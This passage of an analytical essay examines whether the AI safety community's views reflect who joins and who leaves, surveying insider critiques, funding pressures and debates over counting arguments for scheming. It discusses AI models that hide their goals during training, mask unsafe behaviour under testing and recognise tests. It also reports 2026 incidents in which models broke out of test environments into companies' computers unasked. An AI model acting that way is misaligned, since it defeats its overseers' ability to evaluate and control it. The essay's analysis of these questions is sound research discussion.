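People who leave a safety job at one of these companies may be more worried than the colleagues who stay. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that people at the company who focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes a week in which at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, whose resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril". A count of departures from safety teams would include him, even though he was clearly still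 worried.

### What it would take to measure loss of conviction

These datasets record whether people still answer surveys, attend events or hold certain jobs, but none measures loss of conviction. The winter survey of effective altruists came closest. It covered why people were dissatisfied, but not whether they still believed the case for AI risk.

Asking former members years later why they left would help, but they may misremember. In the winter survey, Rethink Priorities asked people to recall how satisfied they had been shortly after the FTX collapse. Those who had also answered at the time recalled an average of 6.9, but they had given 7.4. They may have been thinking of a slightly later period, when more details of the fraud had come out. Someone who left AI safety because of burnout and became skeptical afterward could similarly remember the skepticism as the reason.

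A better study would ask people what they think of each premise when they join, and then track everyone, including those who leave. But it would be hard to find enough doubters. If 40% of doubters and 20% of believers left within five years, the study would need about 80 people in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. In the invented community from the theory section, 9.7% of the people who joined denied a premise. At that rate, finding 80 doubters would require about 800 new members, more than all the fellows in Clay's dataset.

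A one-year study would need to be much larger, because few people leave in a year. Distinguishing a 10% dropout rate from a 5% one would take about 430 people in each group. Several programs would have to combine their fellows into one sample and keep trying to find people long after they had stopped replying to emails.

### Joining probably filters more than leaving

Without such a study, it is a matter of judgment whether the field's views depend more on who joins or on who leaves. One reason to think joining matters more is that the field nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025, so most of its current workers arrived recently and have had little time to leave. Their views mostly reflect who chose to join and whom the organizations accepted.

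Self-selection at entry also looks strong. About 30% of the American voters polled in 2023 did not agree that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 7% of Soares's Harvard audience. If the audience had been drawn from those voters, people who didn't agree would have been about a sixth as likely to attend as people who did. Students and academics in Massachusetts differ from voters in many other ways, so the comparison is rough. But it leaves out the further sorting by applications and admissions.

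Suppose that 10% of the people who join are doubters and that, as Todd guessed for highly engaged effective altruists, 20% of all members leave within five years. Departures would then have the same effect as the sorting at the lecture only if about 85% of the doubters left, compared with 13% of everyone else. That seems unlikely, since so many people leave because of jobs, burnout and family.

A low dropout rate doesn't rule this out, however. If 10% of members were doubters and all of them left while everyone else stayed, the community would lose all of its internal opposition with a dropout rate of only 10%. Todd expected that same rate for the most committed effective altruists over five years.

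Departures also matter more among people who joined the field earliest, because they have had more years to leave and they wrote many of the essays that newcomers read. If doubters have been leaving since the early 2000s, even slowly, the field's most influential members could be more alike in their views than its recent recruits.

Strict admissions can make departures look less important. A program that accepts only applicants who already share its goals will probably lose fewer of them later, so its high retention rate may partly reflect how few doubters it admitted.

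## Interviews and published critiques: which objections current members voice

Counts of departures don't show which of the people who stay have doubts. Those doubts become known only if people publish them or are asked. Ben Garfinkel and Katja Grace published detailed objections to the case for AI risk while working in the field. For doubters who publish nothing, the best evidence is a small set of interviews.

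### Twenty-two skeptics

*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reports interviews with 22 effective altruists. Lukas Trötzmüller began the project because he kept talking to effective altruists who doubted that AI safety was so important. He recruited participants on Reddit, Slack and Facebook with an invitation aimed at people who thought the risk was small and the worry overblown. He interviewed only those who denied that general AI could plausibly cause human extinction, or who thought effective altruism overrated AI safety as a cause.

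Most of them were on the edge of the AI safety community or outside it. About 65% spent five hours a week or less on effective altruism of any kind. About 60% had spent no more than 50 hours in total reading, thinking or talking about AI safety. By comparison, the median skeptic in FRI's study spent 80 hours on it in eight weeks. A quarter worked with AI or studied it.

Trötzmüller sorted their reasons for finding the risk implausible under 20 headings but didn't count how many people gave each reason, so the list shows the range of their objections but not which were most common.

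At least six of the headings dispute the capability premise. One interviewee thought current systems only capture statistical relationships, and that their success isn't evidence that the missing ingredients of intelligence are any closer. Another, a translator, had heard for decades that machines would soon take over the profession but still had to fix their errors. Later progress has weakened several of these objections. One person doubted that a computer could give a reasonable answer to any complex question, and three years later AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

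Other objections concern the last premise, that an AI's attempt to take power would succeed. Interviewees said that the world is too chaotic for even a very intelligent system to steer, and that an AI would need money, helpers and physical equipment, and somebody would notice it acquiring them. One argued that people are powerful because millions of them cooperate, so a single AI would be up against all of civilization. Faster progress in AI has weakened these objections less, although the last one assumes there would be only one AI.

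One interviewee disputed the premise that AI systems will seek power, arguing that a system won't learn to avoid being switched off unless its training penalizes being switched off. The usual reply is that a system able to plan could work out that it can't finish a task while it is off. When Trötzmüller pressed the point, the interviewee accepted that an AI could make plans with several steps, but denied that staying switched on could be one of those steps in anything like current systems.

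Other interviewees objected to the attention the field receives. Some thought it already had enough talented people, or that small institutes without access to the leading models would discover little. One asked why nobody was discussing a total ban on AI development if the danger was so great. Part of the community now calls for something close to a ban. Others distrusted the community because so many of its arguments seemed to come from a few thinkers, or because people who had worked on a problem for years would find it hard to admit that it was minor.

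Trötzmüller had planned to report how many interviewees doubted the danger and how many only thought the cause was overrated. He gave up because people discussing whether the cause was overrated kept returning to whether the danger was real, which made objections to the premise hard to separate from objections to the strategy in conversation.

He had studied AI safety for about 150 hours and believed the risk was substantial. He found few of the arguments convincing, didn't meaningfully change his mind, and concluded that the field should explain itself better. That may be right, but Trammell's filter would also leave many objections undeveloped, including good ones. A commenter suggested that anyone looking for strong arguments should interview people who had studied the subject longer.

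Doubters were easy to find in effective altruism in 2022, since one volunteer with a few forum posts found 22 to interview. But the invitation asked for skeptics, so the interviews can't show how common doubters were.

### Garfinkel on the classic arguments

Garfinkel had studied the subject for much longer. He was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that did much to establish the study of AI risk. Garfinkel (2018) argued for measured skepticism in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London. He went further in a 158-minute interview, which Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. There he mainly criticized the arguments in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays.

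One of his objections concerned what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single system jumps from modest to superhuman abilities while the rest of the world stays much the same. If many systems improve gradually instead, people will probably see small failures before large ones and have time to fix them. This weakens the misalignment and catastrophe premises, which are more plausible if there is no warning, but doesn't affect the capability premise.

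He also questioned how the classic arguments separate intelligence from goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, but that doesn't show which systems developers will build. In machine learning, the training that makes a system competent also shapes what it tries to do. A household robot that hasn't learned what its owners want from a clean house will clean badly, so few people would buy it.

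He objected to the power-seeking premise on similar grounds. Even if most possible goals would give a system reasons to seek power, developers don't choose goals at random. Most ways of putting together the parts of an airplane produce something that can't fly, but we can infer very little from that about the airplanes engineers build.

These objections all have good replies. Gradual progress gives less warning if systems learn to hide their failures, and Navaie points out that a system that masks unsafe behavior during testing would appear to pass. The robot example works best for faults that customers can see, but a system might do everything its owners could check and still have goals they would reject.

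In a discussion of the interview, one commenter argued that the classic arguments had been applied too literally but weren't wrong. Newer versions of the case still use orthogonality and the tendency of different goals to favor seeking power, but add premises and evidence. The commenter thought this should make people more confident that the field had got the basic issues right since the 2000s. But Garfinkel said that if the community had failed to notice problems with the old arguments until recently, it should also worry about its ability to assess new ones.

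When a community replaces its arguments but keeps its conclusion, it may have been right from the start and expressed its reasons badly at first. Or the people who stopped believing the conclusion along with the arguments may have left. The history of the arguments doesn't show which is true, so the new arguments have to be examined separately. Garfinkel later did some of this, and Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* lists his review of Carlsmith's report as recommended reading.

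Garfinkel's criticism led one listener to lower their estimate of the chance of a very rapid takeoff (a jump to far more powerful AI in under six months) this century from 10–30% to 5–20%. The estimate had been about 50% after they read *Superintelligence*, but had already fallen before the interview. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* is by a member of a reading group who recorded 80 minutes of video over two sessions. This person strongly recommended the interview but noted that a podcast is harder to analyze closely than an article.

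The doubts predated the interview. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel said he had recorded the episode about a year before its release. He also said that many people in the community, himself included, had become more skeptical of the classic arguments, and he thought something had gone wrong in how the community had assessed them. For a while, then, newcomers were reading arguments that some experienced members no longer fully believed.

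Despite his criticisms, Garfinkel supported the field's continued growth and believed that working on AI was among the best ways to affect the long-term future, according to 80,000 Hours. He thought the arguments deserved more scrutiny before people committed so much money and so many careers to them.

*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a response to his 2018 talk, pointed to a gap that his criticism only partly filled: "We have no good critics." Its writer knew of nobody who was both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously invested in doing so, which is the shortage Trammell's filter would produce. Machine learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments so obviously wrong that they deserved only a brief dismissal.

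### Grace's list of gaps

Grace's critique is more detailed than the two objections described earlier suggest. She began with the claim that AI systems will have goals, which could describe very different machines. A thermostat pushes a room toward 68 degrees. A cleverer one might also control the windows, and an extreme one would buy research, influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68. Grace argued that only systems near this extreme, which take every good opportunity to advance a goal, have a reason to control everything.

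She called systems that push toward a goal less consistently "pseudo-agents" and thought businesses might often prefer them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. A useful AI system could therefore have goals in the everyday sense without having the kind that the rest of the argument for AI risk depends on.

On misalignment, Grace challenged Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. He had argued that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. Without a dislike of boredom, for example, the best possible world might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks very wrong, yet AI systems trained on photographs don't leave out noses. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as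 a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but she argued that systems that learn values from examples should make smaller mistakes.

One answer, from her own essay, is that training might produce a system that understands what its trainers want and pretends to want it too, until it is free to act differently. Its real goals could be almost anything, however well it had imitated human ones. Another answer is that drawing a typical face is easier than searching all possible images for the one a face-recognition program scores highest. Such a search can find images that score very well but look nothing like a face, and an AI that searches hard for the best way to satisfy its idea of human values could go wrong in the same way. The comparison with faces is therefore good evidence that AI can learn what people value, but much weaker evidence that it will act on those values.

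Grace also observed that seeking power takes time, so it makes sense only for a system that cares about the distant future. For example, someone playing chess against the clock shouldn't pause to raise money for better chess training. The counterargument is that companies want systems that can run long projects. But a project lasting months still gives a system much less reason to seize power than a goal with no end date.

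For each gap, Grace described what the world might look like if the gap mattered, which makes her objections easier to check. In one world, most demand is for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn one input into one output, and there are few real agents. That no longer looks right, because AI companies have invested heavily in agents. In another, which remains possible, AI systems make clever plans to keep Walmart profitable but never try to take over anything else, because their designers didn't train that kind of behavior into them.

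She presented all this as a list of gaps, some of which other people might already have filled. Her essay is still clear evidence against the idea that insiders never attack the premises. Together, her essay and Garfinkel's interview contain serious objections to each of the five premises except the one about capability.

### Critiques since 2022

Insiders still dispute some premises of AI risk arguments. When Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, MacAskill wrote that they relied on a weak analogy with evolution and assumed, without saying so, a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He also thought they treated any misalignment as catastrophic. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, made a similar complaint about the sudden jump. Their criticism resembles Garfinkel's from five years earlier. Soares and Yudkowsky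 answer that, however gradual the progress, some system will be the first strong enough to take over, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on that one.

MacAskill's objection is partly one of degree, since he rejected particular arguments for near-certain doom and kept a lower estimate of his own.

People in the field also disagree more than its public statements suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them opposed this and other standard views than the interviewer had expected. One commenter noticed that the experts' complaints about the field fell into two halves, each criticizing the other. Some experts wanted AI safety to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme,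 while others wanted it to be more independent of the AI companies and to do more on policy.

Many of the field's most prominent arguments are also about strategy. In 2026, Transformer assumed the danger from AI was real and criticized the movement for raising the alarm before building a broad political coalition that could have channeled people's anger, a decision it linked to a violent attack.

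| Critique | Kind of objection | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Trötzmüller's interviewees, 2022 | Premise, degree and strategy | Capability, catastrophe, the field's share of resources |
| Garfinkel, 2018–2020 | Premise | Misalignment, power-seeking, sudden jumps in ability |
| Grace, 2022 | Premise | Goals, misalignment, power-seeking |
| *Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024 | Mixed | Whether takeover is the main threat, what the field should do |
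| MacAskill's book review, 2025 | Premise and degree | Sudden jumps in ability, near-certainty of doom |
| Transformer, 2026 | Strategy | Raising the alarm without a broad coalition |

Garfinkel, Grace and MacAskill disputed premises under their own names, but none of them argued that the field should shrink, and all three went on working on AI or urging others to. Some of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought the field had too many people and too much money, but he didn't name them, and few were involved enough to lose much if it shrank. The rarest insider critic is therefore someone who has spent years in AI safety and says publicly that most of it should stop, and such a person would have good reason to leave.

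### Money, reputation and effort

A critic inside the field may depend on the people she criticizes for her job, her audience and most of her friends. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe a hypothetical but realistic student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the community's forums. She takes a job at an AI company because of what she has read, and later keeps up with safety research on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues studied forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. If they are right, a member who publicly rejects a central premise risks her job, her audience and her friendships at the same time.

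The most detailed account of these risks concerns a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticized the methods and values behind existential risk research but did not deny that AI is dangerous. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and had chosen about half of the reviewers expecting them to disagree. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish. Some senior scholars tried to stop the paper because they feared losing funding if it offended major donors. Others thanked the pair privately but didn't want their names connected with the paper.

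Cremer said she didn't know whether the fear of losing funding was justified, and funders quickly denied that it was. One wrote that such criticism would not count against anyone in his decisions. Another said that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp did not speak for Open Philanthropy. MacAskill apologized for what they had been through and offered to help fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism.

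Cremer replied to these assurances that what mattered was how people lower down behaved. Researchers with influence over junior colleagues' jobs and grants believed that donors would retaliate, and they acted on that belief. People in the field can suppress criticism for a donor's sake even if the donor welcomes it, so the assurances address only part of the problem.

Some reviewers may also have objected because they thought the paper was bad. One commenter found it too broad and said it often asserted claims without arguing for them. The commenter also asked what the attempts to prevent publication had involved and whether anyone had really threatened to withdraw funding. Refusing to fund weak work isn't necessarily suppressing dissent, but a reviewer who shares the field's assumptions may find it hard to tell weak work from unwelcome work. The episode is good evidence that people were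 afraid to be associated with criticism of central figures, but weaker evidence that anyone would have punished them for it.

A group of effective altruists who published a long critique in early 2023 said they stayed anonymous for similar reasons. They feared for their careers, their access to the movement's spaces and their chances of funding. Asked for examples of criticism that fear had suppressed, they answered that there would naturally be few, since nobody had published it. But there would also be few examples if hardly anyone was afraid. Private thanks like those Cremer received are more informative, because they come from people who agreed and stayed silent.

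Researchers with milder views can also lose trust. In 2025, three people left a forecasting organization for a startup that community members thought would speed up AI. A commenter said that such organizations benefit from employing people who worry less about AI, because a mix of views helps correct bias, but that they might now need to hire more carefully. The complaint was about the three people's actions rather than their beliefs, but a manager who wanted to prevent a repeat might find it easiest not to hire skeptics.

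Forum rules add smaller obstacles. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first contribution by hand, and established users' votes count for more. These rules keep out a lot of careless writing, but they also mean that a newcomer who thinks the whole case for AI risk is confused must first get past people who find it convincing. If her post fails, she may never learn whether it was poor or whether it didn't address the replies that regular readers consider basic.

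Criticizing AI risk arguments from inside the movement takes effort, even for members who don't fear the reaction. One effective altruist who was skeptical of AI risk described staying in the movement to write detailed critiques of its arguments. The writer found this very hard, was often tempted to think it pointless, and understood why most skeptics didn't bother. Hirschman expected voice to take more effort than exit, and the likely response to a critique here is a long thread of comments from people who disagree.

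Outsiders face pressures too. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, editors of a special journal issue on AI and power, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Researchers might hesitate to call AI companies' products dangerous if their university depends on those companies, or to call them safe if they rely on Open Philanthropy for funding.

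### Paying for criticism

The best evidence that the community does not generally suppress dissent is that effective altruists held a contest in 2022 that paid for criticism of their movement. One of the top prizes went to Jennifer Lin's review of "biological anchors", a method that forecasts when powerful AI will arrive by estimating the computation needed to train it from comparisons with the brain and evolution. Another went to a critique of the model that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses to compare charities. Both critiques examined how the movement's researchers had reached their numbers without rejecting the movement's aims.

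In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest about AI and divided $225,000 among six winners, most of them more skeptical of the danger than many people in the field. *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, two of the winning entries, dispute steps in the case for catastrophe. The field's largest donor has therefore rewarded objections to the risk argument itself, not only objections to strategy.

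Prizes are a poor way to pay critics for their effort, because most people who enter get nothing. The average prize in 2023 was $37,500. If one entry in 20 won (an invented rate) and each took 100 hours, entrants would have earned an average of about $19 an hour. An enthusiast who would have written the essay anyway might accept those odds, but a skeptical machine learning researcher would earn more from almost any paid work.

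Contests also tend to favor people who know what the judges have already read. This is reasonable, since judges learn little from an essay that repeats a familiar objection and ignores the familiar reply. But it gives members and close followers an advantage over people who stopped reading at the first premise.

*How democratic is effective altruism really* reports a different complaint from Cremer. She said that effective altruists congratulated themselves on their essay competition and left 253 comments on her and Kemp's paper, but adopted none of her suggestions, which included protecting whistleblowers and breaking up large funding bodies. Some of her proposals were radical, and effective altruists may have considered them before rejecting them. Still, comments and prizes are much easier to count than policy changes, so the community may look more responsive than it is.

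Essays about the field's culture also win recognition. One essay in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* argues that the belief that powerful AI will arrive very soon works more as psychological pressure than as an argument. Its writer worries that this belief justifies dropping other principles and compares parts of AI safety to a "cutthroat tournament". Someone who accepts all five premises could still make this objection, because it is about how people in the field behave.

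### The dispute over moderates

In a 2025 debate on LessWrong, Yudkowsky claimed that selection also works against people who think the danger is greater than respectable opinion allows. The debate began with a post about how a person's thinking benefits from working as a "moderate", someone who seeks modest safety measures from AI companies instead of sweeping restrictions.

Yudkowsky answered that moderates are selected for believing things that sound moderate. His examples were the biological anchors forecast, which he said gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, and Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk. He thought both were plainly unreasonable and had seemed sensible only because people wanted to fit in with Open Philanthropy and its circle. In his view, those who followed the evidence drifted away from that consensus and came to be seen as extremists, though he allowed that other extremists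 were wrong.

Yudkowsky had claimed that Carlsmith's report gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. One commenter pointed out that the 80% was for strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system, but agreed that the report was wrong in important ways and had thought so when it came out. Another commenter distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies, since someone can expect catastrophe and still think that small improvements at AI companies are the most useful thing to work on.

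The sharpest disagreement was over hindsight. A participant who had thought about these questions before 2020 said the answers had not been obvious then, and that hearing Yudkowsky call them obvious afterwards added no evidence. A defender compared the reports to a mathematical proof that everyone accepts until someone finds a counterexample, after which mathematicians look back and find an error that had been visible all along.

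The comparison fits Carlsmith's reasoning better than it fits the forecast. A counterexample refutes a theorem, but AGI arriving before 2050 wouldn't by itself show that the forecasters had reasoned badly, because a median date of 2050 already gives that a 50% chance. To show that, Yudkowsky would have to find a mistake in their method, as Lin tried to do in her review.

Some evidence fits his account, since Carlsmith later raised his estimate and the experts in FRI's tournament underestimated the speed of progress. But being wrong about speed doesn't settle how likely a takeover is, and two reports chosen after the fact are a small sample for inferring what drives a whole group's beliefs.

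If Yudkowsky is even partly right, the community loses people or opinions at both ends of the range of risk estimates. Suppose nine people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 90% and 99%. If the two lowest drop out and the two highest keep quiet, the remaining estimates run from 5% to 60%. The median is still 20%, but the group appears to agree much more than before. If only the two lowest had dropped out, the median would have risen to 40%.

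The two kinds of loss would need different remedies. An anonymous survey of members could recover much of what the most alarmed people hold back, since they have usually joined already, but it would miss the objections of people who never joined.

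## Former members and lapsed sympathizers: what they argue and what is new in it

Former members of the AI safety community and lapsed sympathizers have published few critiques of AI risk arguments. Several critics who look like disillusioned believers either never say that they once believed the case for catastrophic risk or hadn't left the community when they wrote. Both groups should still be good sources of objections that current members don't make. Former members can attack the community's premises without risking a job or a grant there, and lapsed sympathizers can say which step of the argument stopped convincing them.

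### An adviser who never accepted the idea

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was for a time director of research at the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The only research he directed there was OpenCog, his project to build AGI, which the institute helped fund in 2008. He gave up the title after the institute turned to other work.

Goertzel published his essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* in 2010, and it is available on the website of IEET, a technology think tank. He was still an adviser to the Singularity Institute and wrote warmly about it, so he was an insider critic at the time. He never says that he had once accepted the idea he was attacking. The essay is mainly useful for showing how early some of the objections appeared.

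The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe will probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel agreed that this could happen in the worst case, but doubted that it was probable. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument in one place, so he put one together from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about people.
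2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it.
4. Unless it began with a provably safe design, such an AI will probably not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first claim plausible but wondered whether greater intelligence might bring greater empathy. He thought human values were robust, since they have changed throughout history and still take many forms. He thought runaway self-improvement was possible, but only after an AI had obviously matched a very intelligent person, and he expected gradual progress to that point. He had no strong opinion on the fourth claim and thought researchers would learn more by experimenting with early systems. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe,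 partly because nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal.

A LessWrong commenter thought Goertzel had misread the claim about values. The commenter saw a greater danger in programmers underestimating how complicated human values are, and so failing to give an AI roughly human values, than in an AI with such values drifting away from them. Goertzel was right that a frightening possibility is not the same as a likely outcome, but someone who gives extinction only a 5% chance could still want to slow AI development.

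Goertzel wanted people to build simple AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their behavior, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. The first part of this plan resembles what AI companies now do, and early systems did not suddenly escape their developers' control.

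However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that models from more than one developer broke out of test environments and into real companies' computers, though nobody had asked them to. Goertzel planned to learn from early systems, and one could learn from incidents like these. But his plan also needed humanity to choose the next step together. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated, and then OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on August 28.

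Goertzel was not a neutral judge, because he was building an AGI himself. He wrote the essay after people influenced by the institute had filled his blog's comments with hopes that his project would fail. One of them compared unproven AGI to the Holocaust. The institute's director still debated him in public in 2012, and *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of things the two agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course.

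### Three mistakes a believer found in his or her own thinking

A person who wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019 is a much clearer case of lost belief. The writer, who had a background in mathematics and computer science, had thought AI safety would be a suitable career and had been confident that the danger was real, but lost that confidence after noticing three mistakes behind it.

One argument was about language. People picture a "self-driving car" as a smart driver with good intentions who sometimes makes mistakes. Calling it a "pre-driven car" would make them picture a machine that follows its manufacturer's rules and fails clumsily when something unexpected happens. The writer tried rewording statements about AI in the same way. For example, "the neural network learned to recognize objects" became a sentence about a fitted model whose output closely matches human labels. None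 of the AI risk arguments the writer knew remained convincing after this rewording.

Another was the wish for a meaningful life. Mathematicians and programmers can already have money, respect and interesting work, so the one thing left to want is cosmic significance, which a career preventing extinction seems to provide. The writer thought this wish could obviously lead to motivated reasoning.

The remaining mistake concerned how people write numbers. Effective altruists write the size of the future in powers of ten, which keeps huge numbers short, but they write probabilities as percentages, where a tiny number needs a long row of zeros and looks absurd. People therefore stop at percentages that are far too high, which makes the product of the two numbers far too high as well. The writer thought there was a good argument that AI safety work had less than one chance in 10<sup>50</sup> of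 being effective, but admitted that the draft defending this figure was very rough.

That figure shows that the bias about numbers can also run in the opposite direction. One chance in 10<sup>50</sup> is about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 166 times in a row. Exponents make an absurdly small probability as easy to write as an absurdly large population, and nobody knows enough about the future of AI to justify that much confidence.

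The language test is more interesting, and it is the part that challenges the premise that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. It does remove a lot of careless drama, but the 2026 incidents are still alarming when described without any words about wanting or scheming. Programs under test issued commands that gave them access to other companies' computers, and nobody had told them to. "Pre-driven" also describes current AI systems less well than it described software with hand-written rules, because nobody wrote down most of what a language model does.

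The worry about language wasn't new either. Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 against imagining AI systems as people, though he thought the mistake made them seem safer than they would be. An outsider couldn't have supplied the writer's report of what believing had felt like and which wishes had supported it. The report is good evidence about one person, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the premises are true. Several commenters seem to have noticed this, since they asked for the writer's arguments about AI itself.

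Valentine, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, whose reasoning workshops many people in AI safety attended, made a similar diagnosis in the LessWrong post *Here's the exit*. He argued that some readers' dread of AI has its roots in older distress, and that thinking hard about the end of the world distracts them from it but also keeps their bodies in a state of alarm, which makes them think harder still. He wrote the post to help people caught in this cycle, not to show that AI is safe. Readers who recognize themselves in his description could still be in danger, so they have to assess the premises of AI risk arguments separately.

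### Counting possible minds

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the most technical attack in recent years on a premise of AI risk arguments. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope don't clearly count as lapsed sympathizers, because they never say in the paper that they used to believe in the danger. Pope is an insider critic, having described himself in 2023 as an "alignment insider". Belrose gives no account of any past belief.

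They were criticizing an argument that AI systems are likely to scheme, meaning to behave well in training while secretly planning to gain power later. Carlsmith had set it out in a report on scheming. According to this argument, an AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because whatever it wants, it has a reason to behave well until it can escape. Many more kinds of schemer than non-schemer would therefore do well in training, so unless we know something else about training, we should expect it to produce a schemer.

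Belrose and Pope answered the counting argument with a parody, using a neural network that had learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, so a rule that gets the 992 examples right could give any answers to the rest. The number of these rules has about 430 million digits, and practically all of them are useless at addition. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should have learned a useless rule instead of addition.

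Networks can learn useless rules. Other researchers had deliberately trained some that were perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passes close to many such networks but does not produce them. Belrose and Pope concluded that the counting argument misuses the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for the faces of a die because dice are designed to land on each face equally often. It would fail if we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, because a die almost never balances on a corner.

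They also doubted that a trained AI would have a separate "goal slot" that could hold any goal. In their view, an AI learns a bundle of habits that different situations trigger, and people describe those habits as a goal afterward. They put the chance that scheming would arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The best reply came from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, in the comments. He accepted that possible outcomes aren't equally likely and argued that a sensible count gives simpler ones more weight. That count correctly predicts that networks learn to add, since addition is a simple rule. But it doesn't make bad goals unlikely, because the simplest goals are not the ones people want. Training examples can't remove those goals if the AI is already clever enough to scheme, since a schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goals are.

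Suppose an AI could end up with one good goal or any of 999 bad ones. If training is equally likely to produce each of them, the chance of the good goal is 0.1%. If training is 2,000 times as likely to produce the good goal as any particular bad one, the chance is about 67%. We can't tell which is right by counting the goals. Byrnes and his opponents disagree about what training favors, and the parody is strongest against people who skipped that question.

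Another commenter cited an AI trained on a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, not to get the coin. This looks like a small version of the problem, but placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed it. Byrnes replied to such examples that a game-playing program is far too simple to scheme, and agreed that counting arguments give negligible evidence of danger if this kind of scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

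In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, told a reporter that people working with AI models now saw every day that the models knew when they were being tested. A schemer would need that ability, so one obstacle to scheming is gone. The break-ins show that models will also take serious actions that nobody requested. But a model can break into a computer to finish its current task without hiding any long-term plan, so neither fact shows that the 0.1% estimate was wrong. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, cites the essay and takes up the argument again, so the question was still open after two years.

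The community's reaction counts against the idea that it ignores attacks on its premises. Carlsmith thanked Belrose and Pope and said that arguments about scheming had received "way too little direct attention", a striking remark about a central part of the case. One alignment researcher who had seen a draft wrote a memo calling the field's foundations partly confused, and worried that lobbyists in Washington were basing proposals on unsound arguments. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* replied to an earlier essay in which the pair put the risk of extinction at 1%. It disagreed strongly but praised them for arguing about substance.

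One LessWrong commenter became more convinced of the risk argument's premise about AI capabilities but lost confidence in the rest of it. The commenter used to think that AI was a long way off and that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were basically right. Within a year, this person expected AI much sooner and thought that theories without data are nearly always wrong in many ways, a change they credited partly to Belrose and Pope. They drew a comparison with supersymmetry, a theory that many of the world's best physicists expected for decades to see confirmed by experiments.

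Another commenter gave up the view that AI systems are likely to deceive their trainers after deciding that good behavior is fairly simple to learn. The commenter estimates that an honest program and a deceptive one differ by only tens or hundreds of bits. If each extra bit halves a program's starting probability, 10 extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely, and 100 make it about 10<sup>30</sup> times less likely. These differences are small only compared with the training data, which could outweigh them many times over. But the data helps only if some of it exposes the deceptive program, and Byrnes's objection applies again here.

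These two people are lapsed sympathizers who were still discussing AI on LessWrong. Nobody drove them out, and the arguments that persuaded them came largely from other people in the same debate.

### The founders of an automation company

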